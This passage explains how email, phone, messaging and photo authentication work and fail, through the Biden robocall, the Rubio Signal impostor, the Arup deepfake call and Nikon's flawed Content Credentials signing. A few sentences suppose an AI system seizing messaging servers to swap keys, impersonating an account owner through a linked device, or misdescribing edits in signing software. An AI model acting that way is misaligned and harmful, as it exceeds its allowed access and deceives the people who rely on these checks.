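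An earlier attempt, the Authenticated Received Chain (ARC), is a reason for caution about DKIM2. Under ARC, forwarding servers signed a record of the check results they had seen. It never became widely used, and *Reclassifying ARC as Historic* (Adams and Levine, 2026) proposed retiring it. DKIM2 will face the difficulty that held back BGPsec: receivers have to keep accepting mail without the new signatures while many servers don't take part.

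### Signatures by the author

SPF, DKIM and DMARC authenticate domains, while S/MIME and OpenPGP let a person sign messages. With S/MIME, a certificate authority ties the minister's key to an email address or a name. With OpenPGP, the minister creates a key pair without a certificate authority, and colleagues confirm the public key by checking it with the minister or by relying on people who have already done so.

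If the minister's key exists only on the minister's laptop, the clerk, the ministry's mail server and a relay like Proofpoint cannot produce the minister's personal signature, whereas DKIM has to trust all three. Companies could use S/MIME in the same way. If Disney had signed its customer emails before they left its own systems, with a key that Proofpoint did not hold, the spammer could not have produced that signature.

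Recipients would still have had to notice that the signature was missing. Hardly any company email carries a personal or company signature of this kind, so most people wouldn't see its absence as a warning.

Personal signing would not solve the re-sending problem either, because an ordinary S/MIME or OpenPGP signature covers the text but not the delivery address. A careful minister would therefore include the recipient, date and subject in the signed text.

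The IETF considered adding S/MIME to DMARC but decided against it, reasoning that S/MIME is meant for authentication between users and that distributing everyone's keys is in many cases "a showstopper". People had promised for years that this would get easier, but in 2026 the IETF's view was that it hadn't. DKIM spread because an administrator can set it up once for a whole domain, and the people who write and read the mail don't have to do anything. OpenPGP requires the most work from its users, who have to find the right key for each correspondent and keep their own safe on every device. If they also use it for encryption and lose the secret key, they lose access to their old mail.

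S/MIME is common in some settings, including government. A ministry that issues certificates to all its staff can configure their mail programs to flag any internal email that lacks a valid signature. A bank can't do this when it writes to millions of people whose mail programs it doesn't control.

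## The cloned Biden voice and caller ID authentication

On the evening of 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a phone call in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice told them, "It's important that you save your vote for the November election." The caller ID showed the number of a local Democrat who knew nothing about the calls. US phone companies had been required since June 2021 to sign calls so that others could detect false numbers, but one company signed nearly 4,000 of the fake Biden calls at the highest level of trust.

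### Who made the calls

The FCC's *In the Matter of Steve Kramer* (2024) reconstructs the weekend from emails, text messages and an interview with Kramer, the political consultant who wrote the script. He included the word "malarkey" because people associate it with Biden. On Saturday he sent the script to an acquaintance, a New Orleans street magician, who used software from Eleven Labs to make two versions that day. The magician received $150.

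He also chose the number deliberately. He wanted a New Hampshire area code because people are more likely to answer a local call, and he searched campaign finance records for someone connected with Biden. He found a former chair of the state Democratic Party who was leading a write-in campaign for Biden. At least one recipient's phone also showed the name of the former chair's spouse, who held the phone account.

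Kramer hired Voice Broadcasting, a company that plays recorded messages to lists of phone numbers. Voice Broadcasting used the equipment of a related company, Life Corporation. Life Corporation passed the calls to phone companies that could put them on the public network, including Lingo Telecom in Texas. By 7:12 p.m. Voice Broadcasting had made 9,581 calls, and Lingo completed 3,978 of them.

The false number helped expose the scheme. The message told people to call that number to stop further calls, so the politician's phone rang 11 times by about eight o'clock. One woman who called said President Biden had called her. The politician alerted the state attorney general's office the next morning.

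Kramer had told the magician that nobody could trace the calls because the number was false. But an industry group that traces suspicious calls back from one phone company to the next identified Lingo. On 6 February the FCC demanded that Lingo stop carrying illegal robocalls (automated calls). The magician went public on 23 February, and Kramer admitted his role three days later.

### How phone companies sign a call

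Caller ID resembles the "From" line of an email, because the caller's equipment can supply any number. Businesses often have a good reason to change it, such as showing their main number instead of an extension. STIR/SHAKEN, the system that US phone companies use to sign calls, is meant to distinguish these uses from impersonation. The name combines the abbreviations of two sets of technical standards. In outline, based on the FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026) and the standards themselves, it works like this:

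1. A customer places a call and supplies the number to display. The originating company, which puts the call on the network, considers what it knows about the customer and the customer's right to that number.
2. The company expresses this as an attestation, a claim at level A, B or C, and computes

   s = Sign(sk, calling number, called number, time, level)

   where sk is the company's secret key.
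3. The signed record travels with the call, along with a link to the company's certificate.
4. The receiving company fetches the certificate, confirms that an approved certificate authority issued it, and runs Verify.
5. If the check passes, the receiving company knows who made the claim and at what level. It can take this into account when it decides whether to connect the call, block it or label it as likely spam.

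The signature covers the called number and the time, so nobody can reuse it for a later call to someone else. That is an advantage over DKIM, whose signatures stay valid when an attacker re-sends Google's email to new recipients.

The three levels make different claims:

| Level | The company put the call on the network | It knows its customer | It has linked the customer to the number |
|---|---|---|---|
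| A (full) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B (partial) | Yes | Yes | No |
| C (gateway) | Not claimed | Not claimed | Not claimed |

The originating phone company signs the call during setup, before anyone speaks, so the signature cannot cover the voice or the words. If Kramer had used his own number, the call could have correctly received level A, and voters would have heard the same imitation of Biden. A genuine call from the president might receive only level B if his phone company had not confirmed his right to use the number.

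A more convincing voice, or an AI system that talked with each voter instead of playing a recording, would therefore not affect the check. The AI system would still need an account with a phone company, and the attestation level of its calls would depend on how carefully that company checked its customers. STIR/SHAKEN also doesn't cover voice messages in private apps, such as the 2025 messages imitating Marco Rubio.

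### Why Lingo vouched for the number

Lingo's explanation appears in the FCC's *In the Matter of Lingo Telecom, LLC* (2024), which settled the case against the company. Lingo had supplied Life Corporation with some numbers, but had also sold it connections that let it display numbers from other phone companies. Lingo's policy was to give calls displaying those numbers level A too, if the customer certified that it would identify its own customers and had verified their link to the numbers.

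Life had given Lingo this certification. Lingo had also researched Life in the past and had a 16-year history of its calls. It did nothing more to check whether Life's customers had a right to the number.

So Lingo's claim to have verified the number relied on Life's assurance, and it was Kramer who had given the instruction to use that number. Lingo's signature was genuine, as Proofpoint's had been on the fake Disney emails, and a receiving company that ran Verify would have got the result "true". When it proposed a fine in May 2024, the FCC (2024) argued that the level A label had made other companies less likely to notice that the number was false.

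Lingo said that it had followed federal rules and industry standards, according to Fortune (2024). This claim was somewhat defensible, because the standard lets each company decide what counts as a legitimate right to use a number. Lingo paid $1 million, half the amount first proposed. It also agreed to use level A only for numbers it had itself assigned to the caller, according to Telecompetitor's *FCC Settles Robocall Case for $1M*. Under that rule, the New Hampshire calls would have received level B at most.

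### The cases against Kramer

The FCC fined Kramer $6 million. It verified 3,000 of the calls, charged $1,000 for each and doubled the total because the conduct was serious. Kramer said he would not pay. In June 2026 the Supreme Court upheld the FCC's power to impose fines but required the option of a jury trial before the government can collect them (Morgan Lewis, *Supreme Court Decision Elevates DOJ’s Role in Future FCC Enforcement Actions*, 2026). The Justice Department would therefore probably have to take Kramer to court to collect the fine.

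New Hampshire prosecuted Kramer on 11 felony charges of voter suppression and 11 misdemeanour charges of impersonating a candidate. Ramer (2025), in *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*, reports that Kramer testified he had wanted to warn people about AI in politics. The defence called the primary a meaningless straw poll because the national party had not approved it. It also argued that he had not impersonated a candidate, because the message never gave Biden's name and Biden had not declared his candidacy in that primary. The jury acquitted him of all charges in June 2025.

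The League of Women Voters and three voters who had received the call sued Kramer and the three companies. The companies settled, and Kramer never appeared in court. In the US District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025), a magistrate judge recommended that he pay each of the three voters $7,500. The court ordered him to pay the $22,500 that November, and he refused, according to Insurance Journal's *Political Consultant Whose AI Robocalls Mimicked Biden Defies Court Order* (2025). All three voters had realised that the caller was not Biden and had voted, so their case does not show how many other people believed the message.

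### How many calls carry a signature

The best recent figures come from two companies that sell call-screening technology. One of them, TNS, reports that 85% of traffic between the largest US carriers was signed in 2025, compared with 17.5% between smaller ones. The largest carriers had made no progress on this measure since 2023, when their figure was also 85% (TNS, 2024). TNS counted seven carriers in that group in 2023, including AT&T, Verizon and T-Mobile.

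TransNexus instead measures calls that hundreds of phone companies using its software receive from other companies of any size. In February 2026, these calls came from 1,557 originating companies, according to TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from February 2026* (2026). TransNexus' customers are not a random sample of US phone companies, so the results may not hold for the whole country.

In this sample, the share of calls that still had a signature on arrival was 38.0% in September 2025, an 18-month low. It had reached 54.8% by August 2026, the highest that TransNexus had seen. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) also gives the share of robocalls at each level, from which the last column follows:

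| Level | Share of all calls received | Robocalls among calls at this level | Other calls for each robocall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33.8% | 1.6% | About 60 |
| B | 5.7% | 3.8% | About 25 |
| C | 8.0% | 7.8% | About 12 |

The shares in the second column add up to 47.5%, and TransNexus does not explain the gap between this and its total of 54.8%.

A lower level means a higher risk, but it is a poor reason to block a call. A company that blocked every level B call would block about 25 other calls for each robocall it stopped, so correctly labeling the New Hampshire calls level B would probably not have stopped them.

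Level A is also unreliable, because companies with many robocalls on their networks use it freely. In August 2026, the ten signing companies with the highest proportion of robocalls gave level A to 71% of the calls they signed. The figure was 89.4% in September 2025, according to TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from September 2025* (2025).

The FCC collected similar evidence from others. The American Bankers Association analysed 12,900 calls that falsely displayed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers, and found that more than half had level A or B. TNS looked at calls in the first half of 2025 from invalid numbers, which no company can properly verify a customer's right to use. Some of the largest carriers had given level A to about 8% of their calls from such numbers, and smaller carriers to 57%.

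A signature on a false claim is still useful because it identifies the company that made the claim. TransNexus advises receiving companies to track each signer's reputation. A company could then give little weight to level A from a signer with a bad record. Tracking reputation would have worked less well against Life's calls if most of Lingo's other customers were honest.

### How calls lose their protection

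STIR/SHAKEN only works on networks that use internet technology. Older telephone equipment can't carry the signed record, so a call that crosses an older network can arrive without it. Some of this loss may be deliberate, since the FCC's *Enhancing STIR-SHAKEN to Combat Illegal Robocalls* (2026) proposes to ban routing calls in a way intended to remove signatures.

One remedy would be to require a separate form of authentication on older networks. Mintz's *Telephone and Texting Compliance News* (2025) reports that industry groups opposed this, arguing that it could divert money from replacing those networks. USTelecom, a trade association, added that the internet-based system was more secure and cheaper. They have a point about the cost of upgrading equipment that will soon disappear, but callers can keep using it to avoid authentication until it is gone.

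Signatures are much less informative when the originating company does not know the caller. The FCC describes two common ways this happens. The caller may have got the number from one company and placed the call through another, or may have bought the service from a reseller, so that the originating company knows only the reseller. Both problems arose in New Hampshire, where the number came from a different phone company and Kramer was two businesses away from Lingo. Originating companies also have a financial reason not to check their customers too closely, because they earn more when they carry more calls.

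Calls from abroad usually enter the country through a gateway company that has no relationship with the caller. The gateway signs them at level C, which helps investigators find where a call came in but doesn't identify the caller. A fraudster overseas who displays an American number can get the same level as an honest caller.

The person who answers may not see any of this, because phone companies can choose whether to show that a call has level A. Showing a tick without a name could do harm. In January 2024, it would have made the false number look more trustworthy. In October 2025, the FCC proposed requiring companies that show a level A mark to display the caller's verified identity too. Mondaq's *FCC Announces Comment Dates for Its Caller Identity Verification Notice* notes that the plan would also mark calls from abroad. If someone had checked Kramer's identity properly, such a display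 could have shown voters the consultant's name while they listened to the cloned Biden voice.

Companies that sign false claims seldom lose the right to sign. A phone company needs a token to get a certificate, and an industry body called the Governance Authority sets the rules for issuing tokens. The applicant must file a revenue form, obtain a company number and register its plans against robocalls, but the FCC found that nobody assesses whether it is a legitimate business. By May 2026, the Governance Authority had permanently withdrawn tokens on its own initiative only over unpaid fees or missing revenue data. It had acted against other companies after the FCC took enforcement action, and said that some companies had corrected their practices after complaints.

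### The proposals of May 2026

On 20 May 2026, the FCC proposed requiring phone companies to investigate the companies that send them calls. They would have to collect and verify information about each one, including its owners' names, copies of their identity documents and a real business address. They would also have to review its compliance with the rules, monitor its calls and cut it off if necessary. The FCC thinks this is more practical than imposing equally strict checks on every customer, since there were 10,872 registered phone companies in April 2026 and 471 million retail phone connections in mid-2024.

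The proposals would also write the three levels into federal rules and limit when a company can assign level A. The company would have to have supplied the number itself, or its customer would have to present a delegate certificate, in which the company that supplied the number confirms that the customer may use it. The originating company would check this certificate's signature instead of accepting a promise. Life could have obtained a certificate for the politician's number only if the politician's own phone company had issued it, so Lingo could not have justified level A.

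Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) explains that phone companies would also have to block unsigned calls at every point on the route. That would not have stopped the New Hampshire calls, because a call at level B or C is signed. The new investigations might not have stopped them either, because Life was an established business with a long record at Lingo and would probably have passed most of the checks on its owners and address. To stop the calls, someone would have had to ask where this particular message and number came from.

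The FCC had some industry support. ATIS, which hosts the Governance Authority, backed the aim of reducing illegal calls in its presentation *Input to Draft FCC KYUP FNPRM* (2026). The VON Coalition (2026), which represents internet calling companies and has a seat on the Governance Authority's board, worried about the burden. It counted at least eight pending robocall proceedings, many with overlapping definitions and rules, and asked for proportional requirements. The law firm Wiley's *FCC Proposes Significant Expansion of Know Your Upstream Provider and STIR/SHAKEN Requirements* describes the closer oversight of attestation as a departure from earlier policy. Companies would have to keep the information they collected for at least four years, and the FCC concedes that collecting so much sensitive data could create new risks.

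Stricter use of the levels could also block legitimate callers. Convo, which provides interpreted video calls for deaf people, told the FCC in the earlier proceeding that its users' calls might receive level C and that phone companies might then block them or mark them as spam. This objection seems more serious than the one about paperwork, because these callers may have no other convenient way to make a call.

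In November 2026, the FCC voted to bar several Chinese telecom firms from direct access to US phone numbers (Phillips, 2026, *Fed up with robocalls?*). Telecompaper's *FCC adopts new robocall rules; allows prisons to jam mobile phones* adds that internet phone companies will need new national security certifications to get numbers directly. These measures make numbers harder to acquire, but Kramer displayed a number that belonged to someone else. They also do not settle the May proposals.

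### Britain's decision not to sign calls

Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, consulted on a signing system in 2023 and decided in early 2024 not to introduce one for the time being. It has relied more on getting phone companies to block calls from abroad that display a British number. A phone company at the border can tell that a call has come from another country, so it does not have to trust another company's claim about the caller. Blocking can also start while some older networks are still in use.

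But some of these calls are genuine. A British traveller who phones home from Spain displays a British mobile number, so companies need a way to recognise phones that really are abroad. The method also doesn't stop false numbers on domestic calls, so it wouldn't have blocked any of Kramer's calls, which started inside the United States.

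## The impersonation of Marco Rubio on Signal in 2025

In mid-June 2025, someone opened an account on the messaging app Signal with the display name marco.rubio@state.gov and used it to contact politicians while posing as the US Secretary of State. STIR/SHAKEN does not cover Signal. The app has its own strong encryption, which protected the impostor's messages in the same way as other users' messages.

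### What the recipients received

On 3 July, the State Department warned all its embassies and consulates in a cable. According to CBS News' *"Unknown actor" using AI to impersonate Rubio, State Department cable shows*, the impostor had contacted at least five people outside the department: three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress. At least two of them received voicemails on Signal, and one received a text message inviting them to talk there. The department thought the impostor was using AI-generated text and voice messages to gain "access to information or accounts".

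Signal users can choose any display name. The impersonator's looked like a government email address but did not work as one, according to an NBC News report quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Email authentication for state.gov could not help because the impersonator did not send an email. A Signal message from Rubio was also plausible, because the public had known he used the app since March, when an official accidentally added a journalist to a Signal group that included him.

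The attempt seems to have failed. Lee (2025), in *State Department warns diplomats of AI impostor posing as Marco Rubio*, quotes an official who called the hoaxes unsuccessful and "not very sophisticated". Goldman (2025) knew of no public evidence that anyone had been fooled. The cable did not name the recipients, and it is unclear whether they noticed something wrong with the voice, phoned the State Department or didn't reply.

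Similar attempts have continued. The FBI's *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025) traces them back to at least 2023. The impostors usually begin with an ordinary text message and almost immediately ask to move to an encrypted app, where phone companies can't screen what they send. In August 2026, Associated Press' *British leader reportedly exchanged messages with impostor of top White House official* (2026) relayed a Politico report that Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, had exchanged messages with someone posing as Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff. He reportedly became suspicious and broke off contact.

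### What end-to-end encryption proves

With end-to-end encryption, only the devices at the two ends of a conversation can read the messages, so the company that carries them can't. *Introducing Automatic Key Verification* (Yen, 2026) explains that the Signal app makes a key pair when a user registers. The secret key stays on the device, and the public key goes to Signal's server, which acts as a directory.

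Suppose Alice and Bob want to talk. Their phones need a shared key that nobody else knows, and they can agree on one over a public network by a method that Diffie and Hellman also published in 1976. The simplest version uses a public number g and a large prime number p. Alice's phone picks a secret number a and sends the remainder when g^a is divided by p. Bob's phone picks a secret number b and does the same with g^b. Each phone raises the number it received to its own secret power, and both get the same result:

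K = (g^b)^a = (g^a)^b (mod p)

An eavesdropper who sees both transmitted numbers has no practical way to calculate K. Signal's actual protocol is more elaborate and keeps replacing the keys, but it builds on this idea. The sender's phone encrypts each message m and uses the shared key to compute a tag:

t = MAC(K, m)

A message authentication code (MAC) is a tag sent with a message. If anyone changes the message on the way, the tag no longer matches and the recipient's phone rejects it. This makes the connection an authenticated channel between two keys. Unlike a signature, the tag can't prove to a third party who wrote the message, because the recipient holds the same secret key and could have computed the tag too.

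The mathematics does not depend on who owns the keys, so Bob can be deceived in two ways. The first is that he has the wrong key for Alice's account. Mallory, an attacker who controlled the directory, could give Bob her own key instead of Alice's, then read his messages, change them and pass them on with valid tags. Yen considers this very unlikely, because it would take a malicious insider or a break-in at a major cloud provider. An AI system that had gained control of a messaging company's servers could substitute keys in the same way.

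In the second, Bob has the right key for an account that belongs to someone other than the person he has in mind. The politicians faced this in June 2025. Their phones could have had the right key for the account called marco.rubio@state.gov, and the impostor would still have owned the account.

### Finding out whose key it is

Messaging apps normally accept the first key they receive for a new contact, and many warn the user if it later changes. This approach, called trust on first use, requires no effort and protects an existing conversation against a later substitution, provided the user responds to the warning. It would not have exposed the false Rubio, because his key was the first one the recipients' phones had received for that account. If the real Rubio had written later, his message would have appeared as a separate conversation, without any warning about the first.

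A more thorough method is to compare codes. Both phones compute a code from the two public keys, in simplified form

code = H(pk(A)), H(pk(B))

where each digest is shortened to 30 digits. If Mallory has substituted a key, Alice and Bob will see different codes. They can read out the 60 digits or scan a QR code from each other's screens. To find a key that matches all 30 of one person's digits, Mallory would have to try about 10^30 keys. If people check only ten of those digits, she would need about 10^10, which is a manageable number for a computer.

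If one of the foreign ministers had met Rubio and tried to compare codes, they would have discovered the fraud at once, because the conversation would not have been on Rubio's phone. Comparing codes remotely with the impostor would instead have supported the deception, because both phones were using the same two keys and the codes would have matched. Signal's *What is a safety number?* warns that the comparison "does not verify anyone's identity".

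The third method is a public log of keys, known as key transparency. Signal introduced one in August 2026. Yen compares it to a ledger in a post office, where a clerk writes down every change of address in permanent ink. It works like this:

1. When a user registers or changes phone number, Signal adds an entry that links the number to a public key. It scrambles the details so that outsiders can't read them.
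2. Outside auditors, including Cloudflare and the security company Trail of Bits, check that each new version of the log keeps all the earlier entries. They sign each version only once, so Signal can't show Alice one log and Bob another.
3. Alice's app regularly looks up her own entry and checks that the key is hers.
4. Bob can tap a button to look up Alice's entry and compare it with the key his phone is using. Each step of the search halves the number of entries left, so a log with a billion entries takes about 30 steps, since log2(10^9) ≈ 30.

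An auditor can't tell a false entry from a real change of phone, so detection depends on the check in step 3. Mallory might be able to read messages for a while before that check, but she would leave a permanent record, which should deter a company or intruder that wants to stay unnoticed.

A key log would not have exposed the false Rubio either. Signal's automatic check of the log works only if the user's phone has the contact's phone number, and Signal hides users' numbers by default. If the number had been available, the recipients would have seen a green tick and the words "Encryption verified", because the log would have had the correct key for the impostor's number. Signal's *What is Automatic Key Verification?* says that someone who passes the check "can still pretend to be another person".

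WhatsApp announced its log in 2023, and its owner, Meta (2023), presented it as an addition to scanning QR codes. Apple's iMessage offers both code comparison and a log through Contact Key Verification, a feature users have to turn on. The Verge's *Apple claims a new iMessage can alert you* (2022) reported that Apple meant the feature for people facing "extraordinary digital threats".

| App | Accepts a contact's first key automatically | Lets users compare codes | Checks keys against a log |
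|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| iMessage | Yes | If the user turns it on | If the user turns it on |
| Signal | Yes | Yes | Yes, since August 2026, if the contact's number is available |

### How many people compare codes

Very few people compare codes, and many who try make mistakes. For *Is that you, Alice?* (2017), Vaziripour, Wu and colleagues recruited 36 pairs of people who knew each other and asked one of each pair to send the other a credit card number. They told the first 12 pairs to make sure that they had the right person and that nobody else could read the messages, but did not mention keys. Across three apps, these pairs compared codes successfully 14% of the time. The other 24 pairs first read an explanation of why keys matter, and their success rate was 79%. Finding the right screen and finishing the comparison took an average of 11 minutes.

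Most of the first group had confirmed each other's identity in their own way, by making video calls or asking questions that only their friend could answer. Vaziripour and colleagues suggested that designers could build on this habit. That was sensible in 2017, but AI imitations have since made a familiar face or voice much weaker evidence of identity.

Technical knowledge does not ensure that people can authenticate a contact. Vaziripour and colleagues describe an earlier study of Signal in which only 7 of 28 computer scientists succeeded. Eight could not find the comparison screen, and four clicked through the warning.

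*On the Pitfalls of End-to-End Encrypted Communications* (Shirvanian, Saxena and George, 2017) reports a test of how well 25 young people with a good knowledge of computers compared codes. When they received a code remotely and compared it with the one in their app, they accepted about 40% of numeric codes that did not match, and about 60% when only one digit was wrong. With the two phones side by side, they made hardly any errors. The participants had nothing else to do and knew that the task was about security, so ordinary users would probably do worse.

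Longer codes are harder for an attacker to match but also harder for people to compare. *The Effect of Length on Key Fingerprint Verification Security and Usability* (Turner, Shahandashti and Petrie, 2023) reports a study of 162 people in which the errors that would let an attacker through became more common as the codes grew longer.

People miss attacks even when they have a strong reason to be careful. *Can Johnny be a whistleblower?* (Häring, Grohs and colleagues, 2024) asked 18 participants to imagine being whistleblowers in an authoritarian state who had to contact journalists safely. A red banner in the app led them to the security checks, but six still missed a simulated attack, for reasons unrelated to the new method the researchers were testing.

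An automatic log spares users the tedious comparison, but they may not understand the result. For *If You Want to Encrypt It Really, Really Hardcore*, Fischer, Keil and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 WhatsApp users in Germany about the app's log check. One thought that chats were unencrypted until the user pressed the button, according to the summary *Can WhatsApp's New Log Really Protect Chats?*. Even if only a minority of users check the log, it can still deter a company from swapping keys, because a large-scale swap would probably affect someone who checks.

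### Messages from a hijacked account

An impostor with a new account has to explain why there are no earlier messages, which someone who gets into the real person's account can avoid. In February 2025, Google warned that Russian-aligned groups were getting into people's Signal accounts, mainly by abusing the feature that lets people use one account on several devices.

The FBI and the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, reported in *Russian Intelligence Services Target Commercial Messaging Application Accounts* (March 2026) that the campaign had reached thousands of accounts worldwide. The targets included officials, military personnel and journalists. The attackers posed as the app's support staff and persuaded people to approve an extra device or hand over their security codes. An extra device gives the attacker access while the owner keeps theirs, so the owner may not notice. With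 the codes, the attacker can take over the account and lock the owner out. The agencies added in *Russian Intelligence Services Continue to Target Commercial Messaging Applications* (June 2026) that the attackers had also begun asking for the keys to people's message backups.

None of this required breaking the encryption. When an owner approves an extra device, the app gives it what it needs to send messages as the owner. On Signal, all of a person's devices share one identity key, so the code that contacts can compare stays the same. On WhatsApp, each device has its own key, and the owner's phone signs the new device's key. In both cases, contacts' phones correctly accept the messages, because the account's owner authorised the device.

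A complete account takeover usually leaves a trace, because the attacker's phone makes a new key and contacts may see a warning. But they would see the same warning if their friend had bought a new phone, which is far more common. The key log also records the attacker's key as the current one for that number. Yen acknowledges that users would need some other check to discover the takeover.

An AI system with a device linked to someone's Signal account could do more damage than the Rubio impersonator. It could read years of messages, copy the owner's style, answer questions about shared experiences and reply within seconds in a conversation the recipient already trusted. It could also do this in many accounts at once. The best protection is for owners to check their linked devices regularly and never give anyone a security code.

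### The Arup video call

In January 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong finance department of Arup, a British engineering company, received an email that seemed to come from the chief financial officer in London, inviting the employee to a video conference about confidential transactions. Everyone else in the conference was an AI imitation of a colleague. Fortune (2024) reports that the employee put aside initial suspicions and sent HK$200 million, about $25.6 million, in 15 transfers.

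According to the Hong Kong government's *LCQ9*, a written reply to a legislator, the fraudsters had prepared the meeting in advance from public videos of the officer, and there was no real conversation. They ended the meeting on a pretext and sent the remaining instructions by instant message. RTHK (2024), Hong Kong's public broadcaster, reported that the employee discovered the fraud only after speaking to head office.

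Arup's chief information officer, Rob Greig, said in the World Economic Forum's *This happens more frequently than people realize* (2025) that nobody had compromised any of the company's systems. He called the fraud "technology-enhanced social engineering". As in the Rubio case, encryption would not have helped, because the fraudsters were on the other end of the call.

The method remains profitable. In November 2026, authorities accused three men of taking $129 million from businesses by using deepfakes to pose as chief executives and lawyers (Kapko, 2026, *Authorities accuse trio of using AI deepfakes to defraud $129M from businesses*). The men allegedly targeted accounting staff.

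### What would have stopped the two impostors

A verified call-back would probably have stopped both impersonations. The recipient ends the conversation, finds the supposed sender's number in an independent source and calls it. The FBI and the Hong Kong police recommend this. The recipient has to place the call, because the caller ID on an incoming call may be false. A foreign minister's office could have phoned the State Department or asked the local American embassy. The conversation with head office that exposed the Arup fraud would have saved all the money if it had happened before the first transfer.

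The obstacle is social, because a junior employee might hesitate to question instructions that are supposedly confidential and from a senior officer. A company can remove that difficulty by requiring a call-back for every large payment and having its payment system hold the money until a second person confirms the payment. It is not clear from public accounts what rules Arup had. As in the LACNIC case, a more convincing imitation would not defeat a call-back unless the attacker also controlled the phone being called.

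An agreed phrase would have worked at Arup if staff had been required to ask for it, because a recorded video can't answer. The FBI recommends one for families. Phrases suit diplomacy less well because a secretary of state would need a separate one for each of hundreds of contacts and would have to agree on each one before the first message. An impostor who hears a phrase once can also reuse it, and anyone who has taken over an account may find it in old messages.

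The Hong Kong police also suggest asking the person on screen to turn their head. That might have exposed the recorded meeting in 2024, but it is a poor long-term defence. Greig later made a live deepfake of himself in about 45 minutes with free software. It was not very convincing, but he is not a specialist, and the tools have improved since.

Signed video would probably not have stopped either impersonation. Arup's fraudsters could not have produced a signature from the chief financial officer's device, but as with signed email, hardly anyone would have noticed its absence. A company could set its software to refuse or clearly label meetings with anyone not logged in with a staff account, but the State Department can't impose that login requirement on a foreign government.

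Häring and colleagues tested a method that fits the Rubio case better. The recipient asks the contact to prove that they control an account elsewhere. The contact logs in there, and the service that runs the account signs a statement:

s = Sign(sk, account name, H(safety number, random value))

Here sk is the service's secret key, and the safety number is the code Signal computes for that conversation. If the State Department had run such a service, the real Rubio could have proved that his Signal conversation belonged to the holder of marco.rubio@state.gov. The impostor could have typed that address as a display name but could not have obtained the signature without breaking into Rubio's work account.

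Recipients would still have to ask for the proof and notice if it named a different account. In the study's pilot, the imaginary government caught three of nine participants because of the new method. After the researchers redesigned the screens, the method misled only one of 18. Signal does not offer the feature, and the prototype that Häring and colleagues started from worked only with Microsoft and GitLab accounts.

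## The Nikon camera that signed a fabricated photograph

In September 2025, the photographer Adam Horshack got a Nikon Z6 III camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane. The camera made a valid signature with the correct key, but the signature falsely certified that the camera had captured the image. This differs from the impersonations of Marco Rubio and Arup's managers, which had no signatures. The picture passed software checks, but Horshack made it to demonstrate a flaw, not to fool the public, and he openly explained what he had done.

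The camera used Content Credentials, a standard for signing photographs, video, audio and documents so that people can check where a file came from. The standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of more than 300 organisations and individuals that includes Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon.

### What a Content Credential contains

A Content Credential is a signed record, called a manifest, that is usually stored in the file it describes. According to C2PA (2025), a manifest contains assertions, which are statements about the file; a claim, which ties the assertions together; and a signature on the claim. Two assertions are required. One lists actions, such as "created" or "edited", and the other, called the hard binding, contains a digest of the file.

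In simplified form, the signing device computes

c = H(assertion 1), H(assertion 2), ..., H(assertion n)

s = Sign(sk, c)

where H is the hash function, c the claim and sk the device's secret key. A program that checks the file later runs four tests:

- Verify(pk, c, s) returns true.
- The digest of each assertion matches the one in c.
- The digest of the file matches the one in the hard binding.
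- The certificate for pk leads back to a certificate authority on the trust list.

The second test fails if someone changes "edited" to "created", and the third fails if someone alters the picture. But the hard binding can leave out some parts of the file, and changes there go unnoticed.

Signing certificates expire, which would eventually make an old photograph fail the check. To prevent this, a time-stamp authority can sign a statement that the file and its manifest existed at a given moment. C2PA keeps one trust list for these authorities and another for the certificate authorities. It established its official list in January 2024, separate from the lists that web browsers use, so that only organisations that meet its own requirements can vouch for cameras and editing programs.

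A valid credential means that the record is intact, belongs to this file and comes from a signer whose certificate leads back to the list, not that the content is true.

### From the camera to the newspaper page

A news photograph would go through these steps if everyone involved used the system:

1. The photographer loads a certificate onto the camera. Nikon's customers requested theirs through the company's cloud service.
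2. When the photographer takes the picture, the camera computes the digest, records that it created the file and signs the manifest. A camera without an internet connection can't get a time stamp, so somebody has to add one later.
3. An editor at the newspaper crops and brightens the picture, so the camera's digest no longer matches. The editing program checks the camera's manifest, keeps it as a record of the "parent" image, lists the changes and signs a new manifest with its own key.
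4. The newspaper's publishing system makes a smaller copy for the website and signs another manifest.
5. A reader's browser or a checking website runs the four tests on the newest manifest and displays the history.

The printed page carries none of this, so someone who reads the paper copy has to trust the newspaper.

Online readers also have to trust the editing program. Unless the newspaper publishes the original file, they can't recompute the camera's digest, so they have to rely on the program's signed statement that the original passed its check. An AI system that controlled the program could describe a large change as a small one, and the new signature would still be valid.

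### What Horshack found and how Nikon responded

Nikon released the signing function on 27 August 2025 in a software update for the Z6 III. It said the function was meant to protect people and companies in the imaging industry from falsification and manipulation. Nikon confirmed a problem eight days after the release.

Horshack first got his camera to sign a picture taken with another camera that had no signing function. In the following weeks he got it to sign the AI-generated pug image. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) stresses that the signed file was an exact digital copy of the AI image, not a photograph of a screen. He did not break the signature scheme or steal the key. The authorised signer signed something it should have rejected, as with Proofpoint's signatures on the fake Disney emails.

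Nikon suspended the service, but at first this only stopped people from loading new certificates. Cameras that already had a certificate could keep signing as long as their owners did not connect them to Nikon's cloud service, which would have removed the certificate. Later that month, Nikon emailed users to say it would invalidate every certificate issued since the launch.

This also hurt honest photographers, whose pictures lost their proof of origin along with Horshack's. Nikon could hardly have avoided that. If an authority knows when a key was stolen, it can reject only the signatures made after that date. But the Z6 III had been able to sign false images since the day the function appeared, so no cutoff date could separate signatures on real images from those on false ones.

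Horshack thought Nikon had done everything it could. heise online's *Photo news* thought the damage was probably minor because few people used Content Credentials yet, but considered the flaw serious because it affected the first link in the provenance chain. It suggested that manufacturers test each other's camera software before release, even if this delays new products.

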